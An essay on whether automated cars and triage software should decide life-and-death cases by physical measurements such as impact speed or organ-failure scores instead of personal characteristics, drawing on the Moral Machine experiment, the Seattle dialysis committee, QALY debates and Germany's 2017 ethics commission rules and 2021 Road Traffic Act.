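# Deciding life-and-death cases by physical measurement instead of ranking people

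## What it means to decide by physical measurement instead of by who people are

Some decisions determine who is exposed to danger, or who gets care first when there isn't enough for everyone. Drivers, doctors and ambulance crews have always made such decisions, and engineers are increasingly writing them into software. One proposal is to let this software use only quantities that an instrument or a quick examination can supply, such as the speed of an impact, a breathing rate or an estimated chance of survival, and to give it no information about who the people are. The proposal has supporters in automated driving and in triage, the sorting of patients by priority when care is scarce.

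Two invented cases illustrate this. In the first, an automated car with one occupant rounds a bend, and two pedestrians are standing in its lane. The car cannot stop in time. It can brake in a straight line and hit them, or swerve into a wall and endanger its occupant. This is an unavoidable collision, meaning that every manoeuvre still open to the vehicle harms someone. In the second, two hospital patients need a ventilator and only one is free. A doctor, or a program that advises the doctor, has to choose who gets it.

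One way to settle either case is *ranking people*, which means giving some people priority over others because of who they are, for example their age, sex, health, occupation or past conduct. A ranking might favour the pedestrians because they are children, or deny the ventilator to a patient whose own drunk driving caused the injury. The alternative relies on a *physical proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for something morally important. For the car, impact speed can stand in for expected harm. For the hospital, the proxy for the chance of dying there can be the SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) score, which rates how badly six organ systems are failing on a scale from 0 to 24. A decision rule is *person-blind* if its inputs include no personal characteristics. Calling a rule *value-neutral* is a much stronger claim, because it means that no choice in the rule depends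 on a moral or political judgment.

Physical measurements are easier to separate from personal characteristics on the road than in the hospital. Impact speed describes an event, whoever steps off the kerb. An organ-failure score describes a patient's body, and health is one of the things by which people rank each other. Defenders of such scores have to separate the present emergency from longer-term conditions such as chronic illness, but a single blood value can reflect both. Safety equipment also blurs the distinction. The transport researcher Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, imagines a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. Software that maximises safety would always steer the car into the helmeted rider. A camera can detect a helmet, but the rule targets the more careful rider, and Goodall suggests that designers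 may have to keep some information of this kind out of the software.

### Three claims a designer may make

A designer who adopts such a rule may claim that it uses no personal characteristics, that it treats people equally, or that it contains no value choices. The first claim is the most modest. If engineers wrote the rule by hand, anyone can test that claim by reading the list of inputs. It is harder to test for a system that learns to drive from camera images, because the images show the people. A rule that uses no personal characteristics can still treat people unequally or contain many value choices.

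Deciding by physical measurement can still treat people unequally. Goodall discusses a 2014 Google patent in which an automated car drives in the middle lane of a freeway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. It shifts away from the truck and toward the small car, presumably because a crash with the small car would be less severe. The software needs only the size and position of the two vehicles. Over millions of miles, though, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, and nobody asked the drivers of small cars. Goodall has the same worry about following distance. If automated cars keep a longer gap behind heavy vehicles, which do more damage in a collision, then small, cheap cars will be in a larger share of the crashes. Their owners may well be poorer, even though the software doesn't use income as an input.

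The claim to be value-neutral can fail even earlier, when the designer chooses the inputs. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) names the pedestrian's age, the size and type of vehicle, and the impact speed as influences on how badly a car injures a pedestrian. It then holds age and vehicle fixed and models speed alone, partly to simplify what it calls the "ethical considerations". Among car passengers, according to the crash research that Goodall cites, the risk of dying at age 70 is about triple the risk at 20. If pedestrians differ nearly as much, a planner that uses only speed mispredicts the harm, and its designers know it. They may have excellent reasons to accept the error, but those reasons are moral ones, since including age would make the physical prediction more accurate.

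In the same example, "equally" can mean identical treatment or equal risk. The software responds identically to a young pedestrian and an old one, but the old one is more likely to die. Choosing which kind of equality matters is a moral judgment, so a rule based on that choice is not value-neutral.

### The five parts of a decision rule

*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) sets out the standard model of a decision under risk. The model has a set of available actions and a set of possible worlds, such as one in which a pedestrian steps into the road and one in which the pedestrian stays put. Each action leads to a definite outcome in each world. A credence function *cr* gives each world a probability, and a utility function *u* gives each outcome a number for its moral value. The best-known decision rule selects the action with the highest expected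 utility, which is the sum over all worlds of *cr*(world) × *u*(outcome of the action in that world).

When several people are at risk, this model leaves two steps implicit. The function *u* gives a single number for the whole outcome, so it already includes scoring the harm to each person and combining the scores. The model also needs a way to choose between actions that score equally. Separating these steps gives five parts, which every rule of this kind has, even if its designer didn't write them all down.

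| Part | Car | Ventilator |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Brake in a straight line, or swerve into the wall | Treat one patient, treat the other, or draw lots |
| Quantity predicted for each person | Impact speed, and the chance of death at that speed | Chance of survival with the ventilator and without it |
| Scale | Deaths only, or injuries graded by severity | Survival to discharge, or years of life gained |
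| Combination across people | Lowest total risk, or most even spread of risk | Most survivors, or the sickest first |
| Tie-break | Stay in lane | Order of arrival, or a lottery |

An option can be chosen only if someone has listed it. Goodall points out that in a tunnel version of the car case, the car might swerve as far as it can without touching the wall, leaving a child in the road some chance of getting clear. The predicted risk can also depend on whose perspective is used to calculate it. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) calculated risk from the perspective of each road user in turn and found that the results generally differed from the risk as the automated vehicle calculates it.

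The scale makes unlike events comparable. Another Google patent, which Goodall reproduces, gives sample values for a car that is stuck behind a truck at a traffic light and can change lanes. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000, colliding with an oncoming vehicle 20,000, and losing the view from a camera 10. Engineers define risk as magnitude times probability, so a 0.001% chance of hitting the pedestrian carries a risk of one point, the same as a 10% chance of losing the camera view. Goodall stresses that these figures are only examples, but the calculation requires some figures, and no instrument can supply them. In 2015, for example, the US transport department valued preventing a death at $9.4 million and saving an hour of travel time at $13.30, so on its scale one life was worth about 700,000 hours of travel time.

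Rules differ most visibly in how they combine scores across people. Suppose hitting the wall would kill the car's occupant with probability one half, and braking in a straight line would kill each of the two pedestrians with probability one third. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) uses these odds to argue that utilitarians, who clearly prefer one certain death to two, no longer have a clear preference here, because utilitarianism is compatible with several ways of evaluating uncertain events.

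*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) contains three principles for combining risks, and applied separately they lead to three different results in this case. The Bayes principle minimizes overall risk, so the car swerves, because 0.5 expected deaths at the wall is lower than 0.67 on the road. The equality principle minimizes the sum of the differences in risk between people. Swerving puts the occupant's risk at one half and both pedestrians' at zero, for a sum of 1. Going straight gives a sum of two thirds, so the car hits the pedestrians. The maximin principle ignores probability and compares the worst possible harm under each option. That harm is death either way, so who is put in danger depends on the tie-break.

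Deciding by physical measurement also requires choosing whose risk to count. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) compares an "ethical" mode, which counts the risk to all road users, with a "selfish" mode, which counts only the risk to the automated vehicle. In the selfish mode, the car goes straight. Neither mode needs anyone's age, sex or occupation, but the two modes endanger different people.

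### A reflex and a rule

A human driver on that bend would have a fraction of a second to react, and few people would take the reaction for a policy on pedestrians and passengers. In an automated car, as Goodall puts it, logic in software replaces instinct, and programmers may have written that logic years before the crash. Giving control back to a human at the critical moment does not restore the old situation, because human reactions are often too slow, as Nyholm (2018) notes in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*. A European Commission expert group, in its 2020 report *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, cites a simulator study in which drivers had two seconds to respond to a sudden failure just before a curve, and none of them kept the car on the road.

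So somebody has to choose beforehand, with time to think and consult colleagues, and can't be excused for having had to react in an instant. They also have to choose for whole classes of situation, without knowing who will be on the road. Their choice then applies to every car that runs the software. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. A tendency to edge toward cyclists, which would be a local danger in one driver, becomes a steady pattern of injuries when it is in a fleet's shared software, even if it is too slight to notice in any one car.

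The contrast is weaker in medicine, because written triage protocols are older than the software and are already general rules made in advance. But when a program applies the protocol, there may no longer be a nurse or doctor at the bedside who can see a reason to depart from it.

In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) objects to the idea of a programmer who writes down the answer in advance. A car that learns by reinforcement makes a long sequence of choices under uncertainty and adjusts them in response to reward signals, so no engineer can foresee each choice. Engineers do set the objectives and how to trade one against another, and Roff would direct the moral scrutiny there. This seems right, but someone still has to decide in advance what earns a reward and how much.

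### Rare dilemmas and everyday risk

Clear-cut dilemmas on the road are rare, as the expert group says, and Goodall adds that the vast majority of drivers will never be in a fatal collision, let alone one that leaves time for reflection. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* calls arguments from such cases too contrived to be of practical use and would keep them out of engineering and policy. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that if such a dilemma did occur, the way tyres and brakes work would determine what to do, because braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving given how little the car would know. Keeling reports the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's argument that a car slow enough to make a meaningful decision is unlikely to face the dilemma, and one fast enough to face it probably lacks the control to choose.

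Keeling replies that a case can be useful even if it never happens. No real gas is ideal, but the ideal gas law describes how pressure, volume and temperature vary together in many real gases. Similarly, we can use an invented crash to isolate one property of an action, such as whether it kills someone or lets someone die, and see whether that property matters morally. This is a good defence of using the case of the wall and the pedestrians to test rules, but it gives no reason to think that a car's behaviour in such moments will much affect the number of road deaths. The ventilator case is more realistic, because a shortage in an epidemic can last for weeks and force a hospital to make the same choice repeatedly.

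An ordinary version of the question comes up on every car trip. A car passing between a cyclist and a line of traffic has a fixed width of road, so giving the cyclist more room reduces the margin on the other side. The expert group found it hard to say when this continuous management of risk becomes a dilemma, so it treats dilemmas as a limit case of risk management.

Krügel and Uhl tested what people want from a car in this everyday position. They asked a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany to place an automated car between two other road users by moving it left or right in 99 small steps. The exact middle gave the lowest chance of a collision, and participants were to assume that any collision would kill everyone involved. On average they moved the car away from the middle, toward the vehicle with fewer people, even when asked to imagine themselves as the passenger. They therefore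 didn't follow perhaps the most obvious physical criterion, minimising the chance of a crash. With one person on each side, they gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car, although that difference was statistically weak (p = 0.088).

The expert group would do more for cyclists by letting policymakers require automated cars to slow down near them and leave them more space. This would apply if cyclists suffer a disproportionate share of deaths for the time they spend on the road, provided that total harm to other road users does not rise. The group describes this as an attempt to correct an inequality and denies that it gives greater value to cyclists' safety. Software can recognise a cyclist by the bicycle, but the group extends similar caution to young children and wheelchair users, which requires software to detect age or disability. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission had told programmers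 to leave age, among other factors, out of crash algorithms. A designer who wants to even out the danger between road users may therefore have to let the software take some account of who people are.

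## Reasons not to rank people

Many ethicists want software to ignore who people are, as a safeguard, even when a designer would use that information to protect cyclists or children. They argue that lives have equal worth, that people disagree about any ranking, that the relevant facts are hard to know, and that a system able to rank people can be misused. All four arguments also apply to a Seattle committee that openly ranked patients in the 1960s.

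### The Seattle dialysis committee

Before 1960, permanent kidney failure was almost always fatal. Dialysis machines could clean a patient's blood, but each session used up blood vessels, so doctors could continue treatment only through a short illness. In 1960 Belding Scribner, a physician at the University of Washington, began using a tube that stayed in the patient's arm, which let the same patient return to the machine week after week. A dialysis centre opened in Seattle in 1962 with far fewer places than people who would die without one.

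Doctors first screened the candidates on medical grounds, and advised against taking children or anyone over 45. Seven anonymous residents, including a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife and a labour leader, then chose among those who remained. They considered each candidate's marital status, dependants, income, education, occupation and church activities, but had no formula for weighing them. Shana Alexander described their work in *Life* magazine in November 1962.

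Many readers were appalled. In 1968 the psychiatrist David Sanders and the law professor Jesse Dukeminier accused the committee of judging people by its own middle-class values, and wrote that the Pacific Northwest was no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys. In 1972 Congress extended Medicare, the public health insurance programme, to most Americans with permanent kidney failure. Paying for more treatment removed the need to choose among these patients, but it left open how a committee should choose when it has to, and it offers no way to avoid the choice when a car cannot avoid a collision.

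### Equal worth

The most common objection to the committee is that it treated some lives as worth more than others. As an argument against ranking people in general, it runs:

1. Every person's life has the same worth.
2. Only a difference in worth could justify saving one person rather than another.
3. Age, sex, occupation and similar features make no difference to the worth of a life.
4. So these features give no reason to save one person rather than another.

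According to *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, the philosopher John Harris defends the first premise by arguing that a life matters because it belongs to someone who takes an interest in it. If two people both want to go on living, their lives have equal value, however long or pleasant each is likely to be. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist at the Technical University of Munich who sat on Germany's ethics commission, reaches a similar conclusion about cars in the university's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. He says that if a car must hit either a child or an older person, age should not determine which one it hits, because human dignity is inviolable, which is also a principle of German constitutional law.

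The second premise is the easiest to attack, because two people of equal worth may have had very unequal shares of life. In *Intergenerational Equity*, the health economist Williams (1997) explores the idea of a "fair innings", a normal span of healthy life, such as seventy years, to which everyone is entitled. On this view, anyone who dies earlier has been denied part of that entitlement, and any years beyond it are extra. Someone could therefore save a 25-year-old rather than a 75-year-old to make their shares of life more equal, without thinking the younger person's life is worth more.

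Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel defended the use of age in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (2009). They compared eight principles, including lotteries, treating the sickest first and saving the most lives, and they counted priority for the young as helping the worst-off. They argued that age differs from race or sex because everyone passes through each stage of life. A lasting rule that favours the young therefore benefits and burdens the same person at different times. They proposed giving the highest priority to adolescents and young adults, ahead of both infants and the old.

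On Harris's account, the old can reply that a 75-year-old who wants to go on living stands to lose everything she has left, just as a 25-year-old does. The fair innings idea also implies that men should get some priority over women of the same age, because men die younger on average and the idea is to even out lifespans. I doubt many people would accept this, and those who reject it need some further reason for letting age count.

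Ranking patients by expected benefit can also disadvantage disabled people. Health economists often measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which multiply each year of life by a weight for health, with 1 for full health and 0 for a state as bad as being dead. *Refined utilitarianism in practice* describes two patients who need the same life-extending surgery. One would recover full health, while the other would still have a moderate disability, with a weight of, say, 0.7. If each would live ten more years, the surgery yields 10 QALYs for the first patient and 7 for the second, so a hospital that maximises QALYs treats the first. Harris calls this double jeopardy, since the second patient has already suffered the disability and now loses the surgery because of it.

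*Disability, discrimination and death* defends counting quality of life. It argues that a patient who can choose between two treatments will prefer the one that doesn't leave her disabled, and that this does not make her own life less valuable. That is true, but she is choosing between two futures of her own. When two patients compete for one operation and quality of life counts, the patient who would benefit less dies. The size of the benefit is also open to dispute. Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, points out that quality-of-life weights reflect the preferences of the general public, whereas patients usually consider their own lives well worth living. The public even rates some states as worse than being dead, so extending the life of someone in such a state counts as a loss.

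The fair innings principle, which counts against the old, can help disabled patients. Williams proposed giving extra weight to the QALYs of people who would otherwise have fewer over their lifetime, according to *QALYs and ageism* (2000). Suppose both surgical patients are 40 and the second has been disabled from birth, so she has had 28 QALYs and the other patient has had 40. Any weight above 10/7, or about 1.43, on her future years would put her first. To apply the principle this way, the hospital must know a good deal about each patient's past.

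The equal worth of all lives is a strong argument against the Seattle committee's use of occupation and church activities, since neither affects a person's fair share of life. It is less conclusive against the use of age, because people can fully accept equal worth and still think age matters.

### Disagreement

Even if some ranking were morally correct, a government or a carmaker might have no right to impose it. According to the argument from disagreement, a rule about who dies is legitimate only if the people it governs broadly accept it, and no ranking is broadly accepted. Researchers have tested the second claim on a very large scale.

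*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories through a website. Each case showed an automated car that would kill one group of one to five characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Of the 13 cases in a session, one was wholly random and the other 12 were split evenly among six features of the characters: species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The website also varied which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

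For each of the nine features, the researchers calculated how much more likely visitors were to spare characters on one side of the comparison than on the other, averaged over everything else in the scene. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list the results:

| Visitors favoured | Over | Difference in probability of being spared |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Pets | 0.58 |
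| More characters | Fewer characters | 0.51 |
| The young | The elderly | 0.49 |
| People crossing legally | Jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| Higher social status | Lower social status | 0.35 |
| The fit | The less fit | 0.16 |
| Women | Men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians | Passengers | 0.10 |
| Staying on course | Swerving | 0.06 |

The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some countries with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where respondents also strongly favoured women and fit characters. The more economically unequal a country was, the more its respondents favoured characters of high status.

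This is only partial evidence of disagreement, because the clusters differ mainly in how strongly they hold shared preferences. Among the 492,921 visitors who completed a survey about themselves, no division by age, sex, education, income, politics or religion reversed any preference. The participants were volunteers, though, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating the data as conclusive.

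The strength of people's preferences still matters when they conflict, as when a car must choose between an elderly person crossing legally and a young jaywalker. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines one way to settle such conflicts, in which the car scores each option using the average weight people give each factor and picks the one with the highest score. Suppose 70% of people care only about age and 30% only about whether pedestrians obey the law. The average weights are then 0.7 for age and 0.3 for legality, so in these conflicts the car always spares the young jaywalker and the minority never gets its way.

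The experiment also gave participants no way to say that a car should not rank people at all. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, gave people that option. Their first study had 2,352 participants in the US and the UK. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% preferred to save women. Others could also choose to treat men and women equally, and 97.9% did. When the choice was about age, 77.3% chose equal treatment.

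The wording may have increased support for equal treatment, since "treat equally" was the only option that did not mention killing anyone. In a second study, Bigman and Gray changed that option to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). A smaller majority (61.1%) wanted it to ignore age, and 53.1% wanted it to spare law-abiding people over lawbreakers.

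Participants were much more willing to consider how many people would be saved. According to Paulo and colleagues, 81.6% of participants in the second study preferred to save more lives and 17.9% chose equal treatment. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, interprets the same supplementary data the opposite way, with 81.6% choosing equal treatment. Hölzer's reading seems unlikely, because the corresponding figure in the first study was 39.7%, and Bigman and Gray say lawfulness was the only substantial change between the two studies.

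Awad, Dsouza and colleagues published a reply alongside the comment. They noted that the new wording had lowered the share choosing equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, and that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe equal treatment just as accurately. They also had unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine visitors, who had used sliders to say how much each feature should matter and could choose equality by moving a slider to the middle. Equality was the most common answer on sex and fitness, but most visitors still favoured the young over the old. The only clear reversal was on social status, where visitors had favoured high-status characters in the scenarios but chose equality on the slider.

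The slider data also have a weakness, because each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices. Paulo and colleagues suggest that people may not have wanted to contradict themselves. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) reports a later experiment that avoided both the sliders and the vague word "equally". Its 102 participants were offered specific ways of ignoring personal features, such as choosing at random. They chose one of these in only 41% of answers about a child and an elderly person, compared with 90% of answers about a man and a woman. The sample is small, but together with the 77% and 61% from the earlier studies, the result suggests that many people have no settled view on age, or at least that their view changes with the wording of the question.

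A sceptic can use this evidence against the argument. If a rule about who dies needs broad acceptance, so does a rule that ignores age, because that is also a policy somebody imposes. A large minority, perhaps a majority, would reject such a rule. Awad and colleagues predict a strong backlash the first time a car that ignores age kills a child in a dilemma.

Defenders can reply that people find it easier to live with a rule that ignores personal features than with a ranking made by someone else. Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara found in 2021 that people were outraged when a car was programmed to deliberately kill members of one social group, even when the victims were not from the group they favoured, and that they were less outraged when it killed at random. I find this reply convincing for sex and status, where most people already want the car to ignore the difference. For age, it is a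 reason for caution, but a legislature that gave children some priority could point to a good deal of public support.

### Ignorance

The argument from ignorance is that cars and clinicians usually can't establish the facts that a ranking needs. Its premise is that a decision rule should use a fact only if the person or machine applying the rule can establish it reliably in the time available. Even an agreed ranking would be of little use to a car that could not identify the people involved.

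The Moral Machine experiment assumed that a car could tell a doctor from a homeless person and predict with certainty who would die. Hölzer says that current driving systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, and can't always count the people in front of them. Some errors also affect particular groups, such as children, who are harder for sensors to detect because they are smaller. To correct this, developers may have to label children as children in the training data. They may therefore need personal information to build a car that detects everyone equally well, even if the rule for choosing a manoeuvre never uses it.

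Social worth is similarly hard for doctors to judge. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Spain's intensive care society proposed prioritizing patients partly by their contribution to society. Benjamín Herreros, Pablo Gella and Diego Real de Asua objected that this contribution depends on too many factors to measure, and that clinicians are not trained to judge it. The Seattle committee had more time than an emergency doctor but still knew its candidates mainly from files.

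Cordeiro-Rodrigues (2022), in *Operative public values as a tool for healthcare decisions*, answers that medical predictions are also uncertain. Early in the pandemic, nobody could confidently predict whether a healthy patient over 80 or an obese, diabetic patient under 30 was more likely to survive. He argues that some facts about social worth, such as a conviction for a serious crime, are easier to establish. He also thinks most people would agree not to put a child abuser ahead of a nurse.

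He is right that uncertainty alone doesn't favour medical criteria. But a hospital can compare its survival predictions with the number of patients who survive, and correct them, while no later event can show whether it was right to judge that someone was worth saving. His criterion also wouldn't settle many cases, because he accepts that most people have the same social value, or that we know too little to tell them apart.

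Age is different again, because it is a simple fact, which a car could learn from a better camera or a passenger's account. The argument from ignorance about age therefore weakens as technology improves. Someone who believes that cars should never choose by age needs one of the other arguments.

### Abuse

Better sensors make the fourth argument stronger. To rank people, a system needs information about them and a setting that determines who comes first. Whoever controls the setting can change it, and the people at risk may never find out. If the likely damage from such changes outweighs the good an honest ranking would do, it is safer not to build the capability.

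The abuse could be commercial or political. One expert quoted by Scimex, a science news site, imagines a subscription service that would prioritize people's lives on the road by the size of their premium. Cordeiro-Rodrigues has proposed a way of storing information about people's social value for clinicians to use in triage. His examples are people convicted of rape, arson and child abuse, but once a hospital's software can look up a patient's record, a later government could add tax debtors or political opponents to the list. Software can also come to rank people without anyone intending it, as researchers have found with language models.

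One might answer that almost any safety system can be abused, and that the remedy is oversight. Even a rule that uses no information about people can be abused. The same expert imagines cars that always sacrifice their passengers selling for a tenth of the price of cars that always protect them. The rich would be safer, even though neither car uses anyone's age or income to decide.

Leaving personal data out doesn't prevent that, but it does prevent the subscription service and the list of political opponents, which depend on identifying individuals. Banning personal data is also easier to enforce than banning its misuse. An inspector can check that a car has no connection to a subscriber database, but checking that a connected car never misuses the data would take continual supervision and trust in whoever sends the software updates. The argument is strongest against features that link a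 person to a record, such as identity, income or criminal history. It is weaker against a rough visual guess that a pedestrian is a child, which would be hard to sell or to use against a particular enemy.

### What the arguments leave open

If all four arguments succeed, they show that certain facts about people should not influence the decision, but they don't determine what the car should do. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman make this point using the philosopher Bernard Gert's definition of impartiality, which says that a choice is impartial if a certain kind of consideration does not influence it. Suppose a car is heading for a woman and can save her only by swerving into a man. To be impartial, the car must not choose by sex, but it may stay on course and kill the woman, choose at random, or alternate between staying on course and swerving from one such crash to the next.

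These rules kill different people, and participants in the same experiment did not like them equally. They took the impartial option 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant choosing at random and 61% when it meant alternating. Each rule can also cause avoidable deaths. Suppose a car is about to hit a mother and her child, and could save either one by swerving. If it stays on course, both die. If it picks at random among all three manoeuvres, both die a third of the time. To avoid this, the designers would have to add a rule about saving as many people as possible, which would need its own justification because none of the four arguments provides one.

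## Laws that forbid weighing personal characteristics

Lawmakers have adopted some of these arguments against ranking people, first in Germany. A German ethics commission proposed rules for automated cars in 2017, parliament enacted some of them in 2021, and the European Union adopted similar wording in 2022. All three texts forbid a car to choose between people by their personal characteristics, but they differ on whether it may kill one person to save several. Germany also passed a similar law for intensive care, but the Federal Constitutional Court struck it down in 2025.

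### The Ethics Commission's rules

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had fourteen members and was chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Constitutional Court. Its members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, the head of the consumer federation, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. They wrote twenty rules, most of them about matters such as liability, data and the handover between car and driver. Under Rule 5, engineers should prevent dilemmas from arising, for instance by limiting cars to environments they can handle. Rules 7, 8 and 9 cover the dangerous situations that arise anyway.

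Rule 7 requires software to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person. The Commission's members had doubts about even this rule because damage to property can also hurt people, and they gave the examples of an oil spill from a road tanker and the collapse of a large city's power grid. Software that minimised injuries would have to predict such consequences, which the Commission thought was not yet feasible. It kept the simple rule because engineers could implement it and it would do the most good in most cases. The rule uses the type of object hit as a rough proxy for harm to people, and the members accepted that this would sometimes fail.

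Rule 8 is about genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another. The Commission held that these depend too much on the particular situation, including people's unpredictable behaviour, for anyone to standardise them or program an answer that is beyond ethical question. It relied on a distinction in German criminal law between an unlawful act and a culpable person. In 1951 the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel described a railway official who diverts a runaway freight car away from a passenger train and onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel argued that the official was not culpable. The Commission likewise reasoned that a driver who kills someone to save others acts unlawfully, but that a court looking back at the circumstances may excuse her. Programmers write instructions in advance and for everyone, so they can't build such excuses into them.

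The Commission also worried about who makes the decision. It imagined a driver on a hillside road who must either risk hitting several children at play or drive over the cliff. A human driver decides for himself whether to accept his own death, but in an automated car a programmer makes that decision for him, even if it is the correct one. The Commission feared that the state could end up prescribing the right way to act in such moments. This is a serious objection to a law that would require cars to drive over the cliff. But programming a car to brake in its lane is also somebody's decision, and the children had no more say in it than the driver. Rule 8 recommends that an independent public agency learn from the crashes that occur, but it doesn't specify what manufacturers should program.

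### Rule 9 and the disagreement over numbers

Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, and physical or mental constitution). It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, that is, accepting the death of some people because it saves a greater number. Under the rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", but those who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who don't.

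The second and third sentences seem to conflict, because software that reduces the number of victims will sometimes hit one person to avoid hitting five. The Commission's explanation is that nobody knows who the victims will be when engineers write the software. Suppose six people will be involved in a future crash, five on one side of the road and one on the other, and each is equally likely to be the one standing alone. Under a rule of hitting the five, each person's risk of being hit is 5/6. Under a rule of hitting the one, it is 1/6. The second rule lowers the risk for all six, including the person who is eventually hit. The Commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand but reduces the overall risk.

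The argument works only if the programming reduces the risk to every road user equally, as the Commission requires. That condition is hard to meet in real traffic. Someone who usually walks alone will be in the smaller group more often than a family in a car, so a rule that always protects the larger group helps her less and may increase her risk. The Commission did not specify how close to equal the reduction has to be.

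It also classified any killing by an automated vehicle as wrong, and held that nobody has a duty to die for others, even if that is the only way to save them. But it allowed that a different decision may be right if several people are already in immediate danger and the only aim is to save as many as possible. The members could not agree on this and recommended further study.

In 1915 the jurist Josef Kohler described a car that can no longer stop, with people ahead of it, to its left and to its right. Whether the driver may steer toward the smallest group depends on who counts as already in danger. One could argue that everyone does, since the car will certainly hit someone, and that the driver may therefore choose the smallest group. One could also argue that only the people straight ahead are in danger until the driver turns the wheel, so steering toward anyone else sacrifices them. Measuring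 speed or distance cannot settle which description is right.

The fourth sentence is hard to apply for a similar reason. A car's occupant takes part in creating the risk and a person on the pavement presumably doesn't, so the car must not save its occupant by driving onto the pavement. But the Commission also wrote that protecting oneself does not automatically come second to protecting innocent people. If the children on the hillside road count as uninvolved, the car must not sacrifice them. Nobody may oblige the driver to sacrifice himself either, so the programmer seems to have no permissible option.

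Even if every such death is a wrong, manufacturers aren't liable for all of them under the Commission's approach, which compares collision-avoidance systems to airbags. When an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it did everything that could reasonably be expected to minimise the risk.

### The judgment on hijacked aircraft

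The Commission based its refusal to offset lives partly on a judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court from 15 February 2006. The Aviation Security Act had allowed the armed forces to shoot down a passenger plane that hijackers were about to use as a weapon, for example against a crowded stadium. The Court held that this would violate human dignity under Article 1 of the German constitution, the Basic Law. Its argument, in outline, was:

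1. The state must never treat innocent people as mere instruments.
2. To shoot down the plane would be to treat the passengers as mere instruments for saving people on the ground.
3. So the state must not shoot down the plane, however many people this would save.

The Commission compares the first premise to the ban on torturing prisoners, which also holds regardless of the consequences. The second premise is easier to dispute. The pilot who fires wants to stop the plane and would succeed even if the passengers survived, so it isn't obvious that anyone is using their deaths. The Commission acknowledged that the judgment is controversial in constitutional law and ethics, but said lawmakers should follow it.

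A car crash also differs from the air force case, in which the air force would be killing particular people whose deaths were practically certain. The software in a car compares the chances of hitting people it hasn't identified, and a pedestrian may jump clear or survive the impact. The European Court of Human Rights gave weight to such chances in the Finogenov case, which concerned the gas that Russian forces used to end a hostage siege in a Moscow theatre. The court held that using the gas did not violate the right to life, even though it endangered the hostages, and a decisive factor was that they had a real chance of survival. The parallel is not close, however, because the Russian forces were trying to rescue the people they endangered, whereas a person hit by a car that swerves to avoid a group gains nothing from the swerve.

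The 2006 judgment would therefore be a strong argument against a German law requiring cars to kill a known bystander, but a much weaker one against a law requiring them to choose the manoeuvre with the lowest total risk.

### What parliament enacted

Since July 2021, section 1e(2) no. 2 of Germany's Road Traffic Act has required vehicles with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system. This system must meet three conditions:

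- It is designed to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it considers how important each is and gives human life the highest priority.
- If every option endangers human life, it gives no further weight to personal characteristics.

Parliament thus enacted the main idea of Rule 7 and the first sentence of Rule 9, but it neither banned offsetting nor required cars to protect the larger group. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (2022) considers it plausible that the Act shares the Commission's and the Constitutional Court's opposition to offsetting, but says developers need a clear statement. There is also a good case for the opposite reading, because parliament left out the Commission's well-known ban and told manufacturers to reduce harm, which most people would take to include killing fewer people.

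A Mercedes representative had said that the company's self-driving cars would protect their occupants ahead of others, such as pedestrians. A decree of June 2022 added a rule against this for cases where a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people. The decree doesn't require cars to put those other people first, so a manufacturer may give everyone the same priority.

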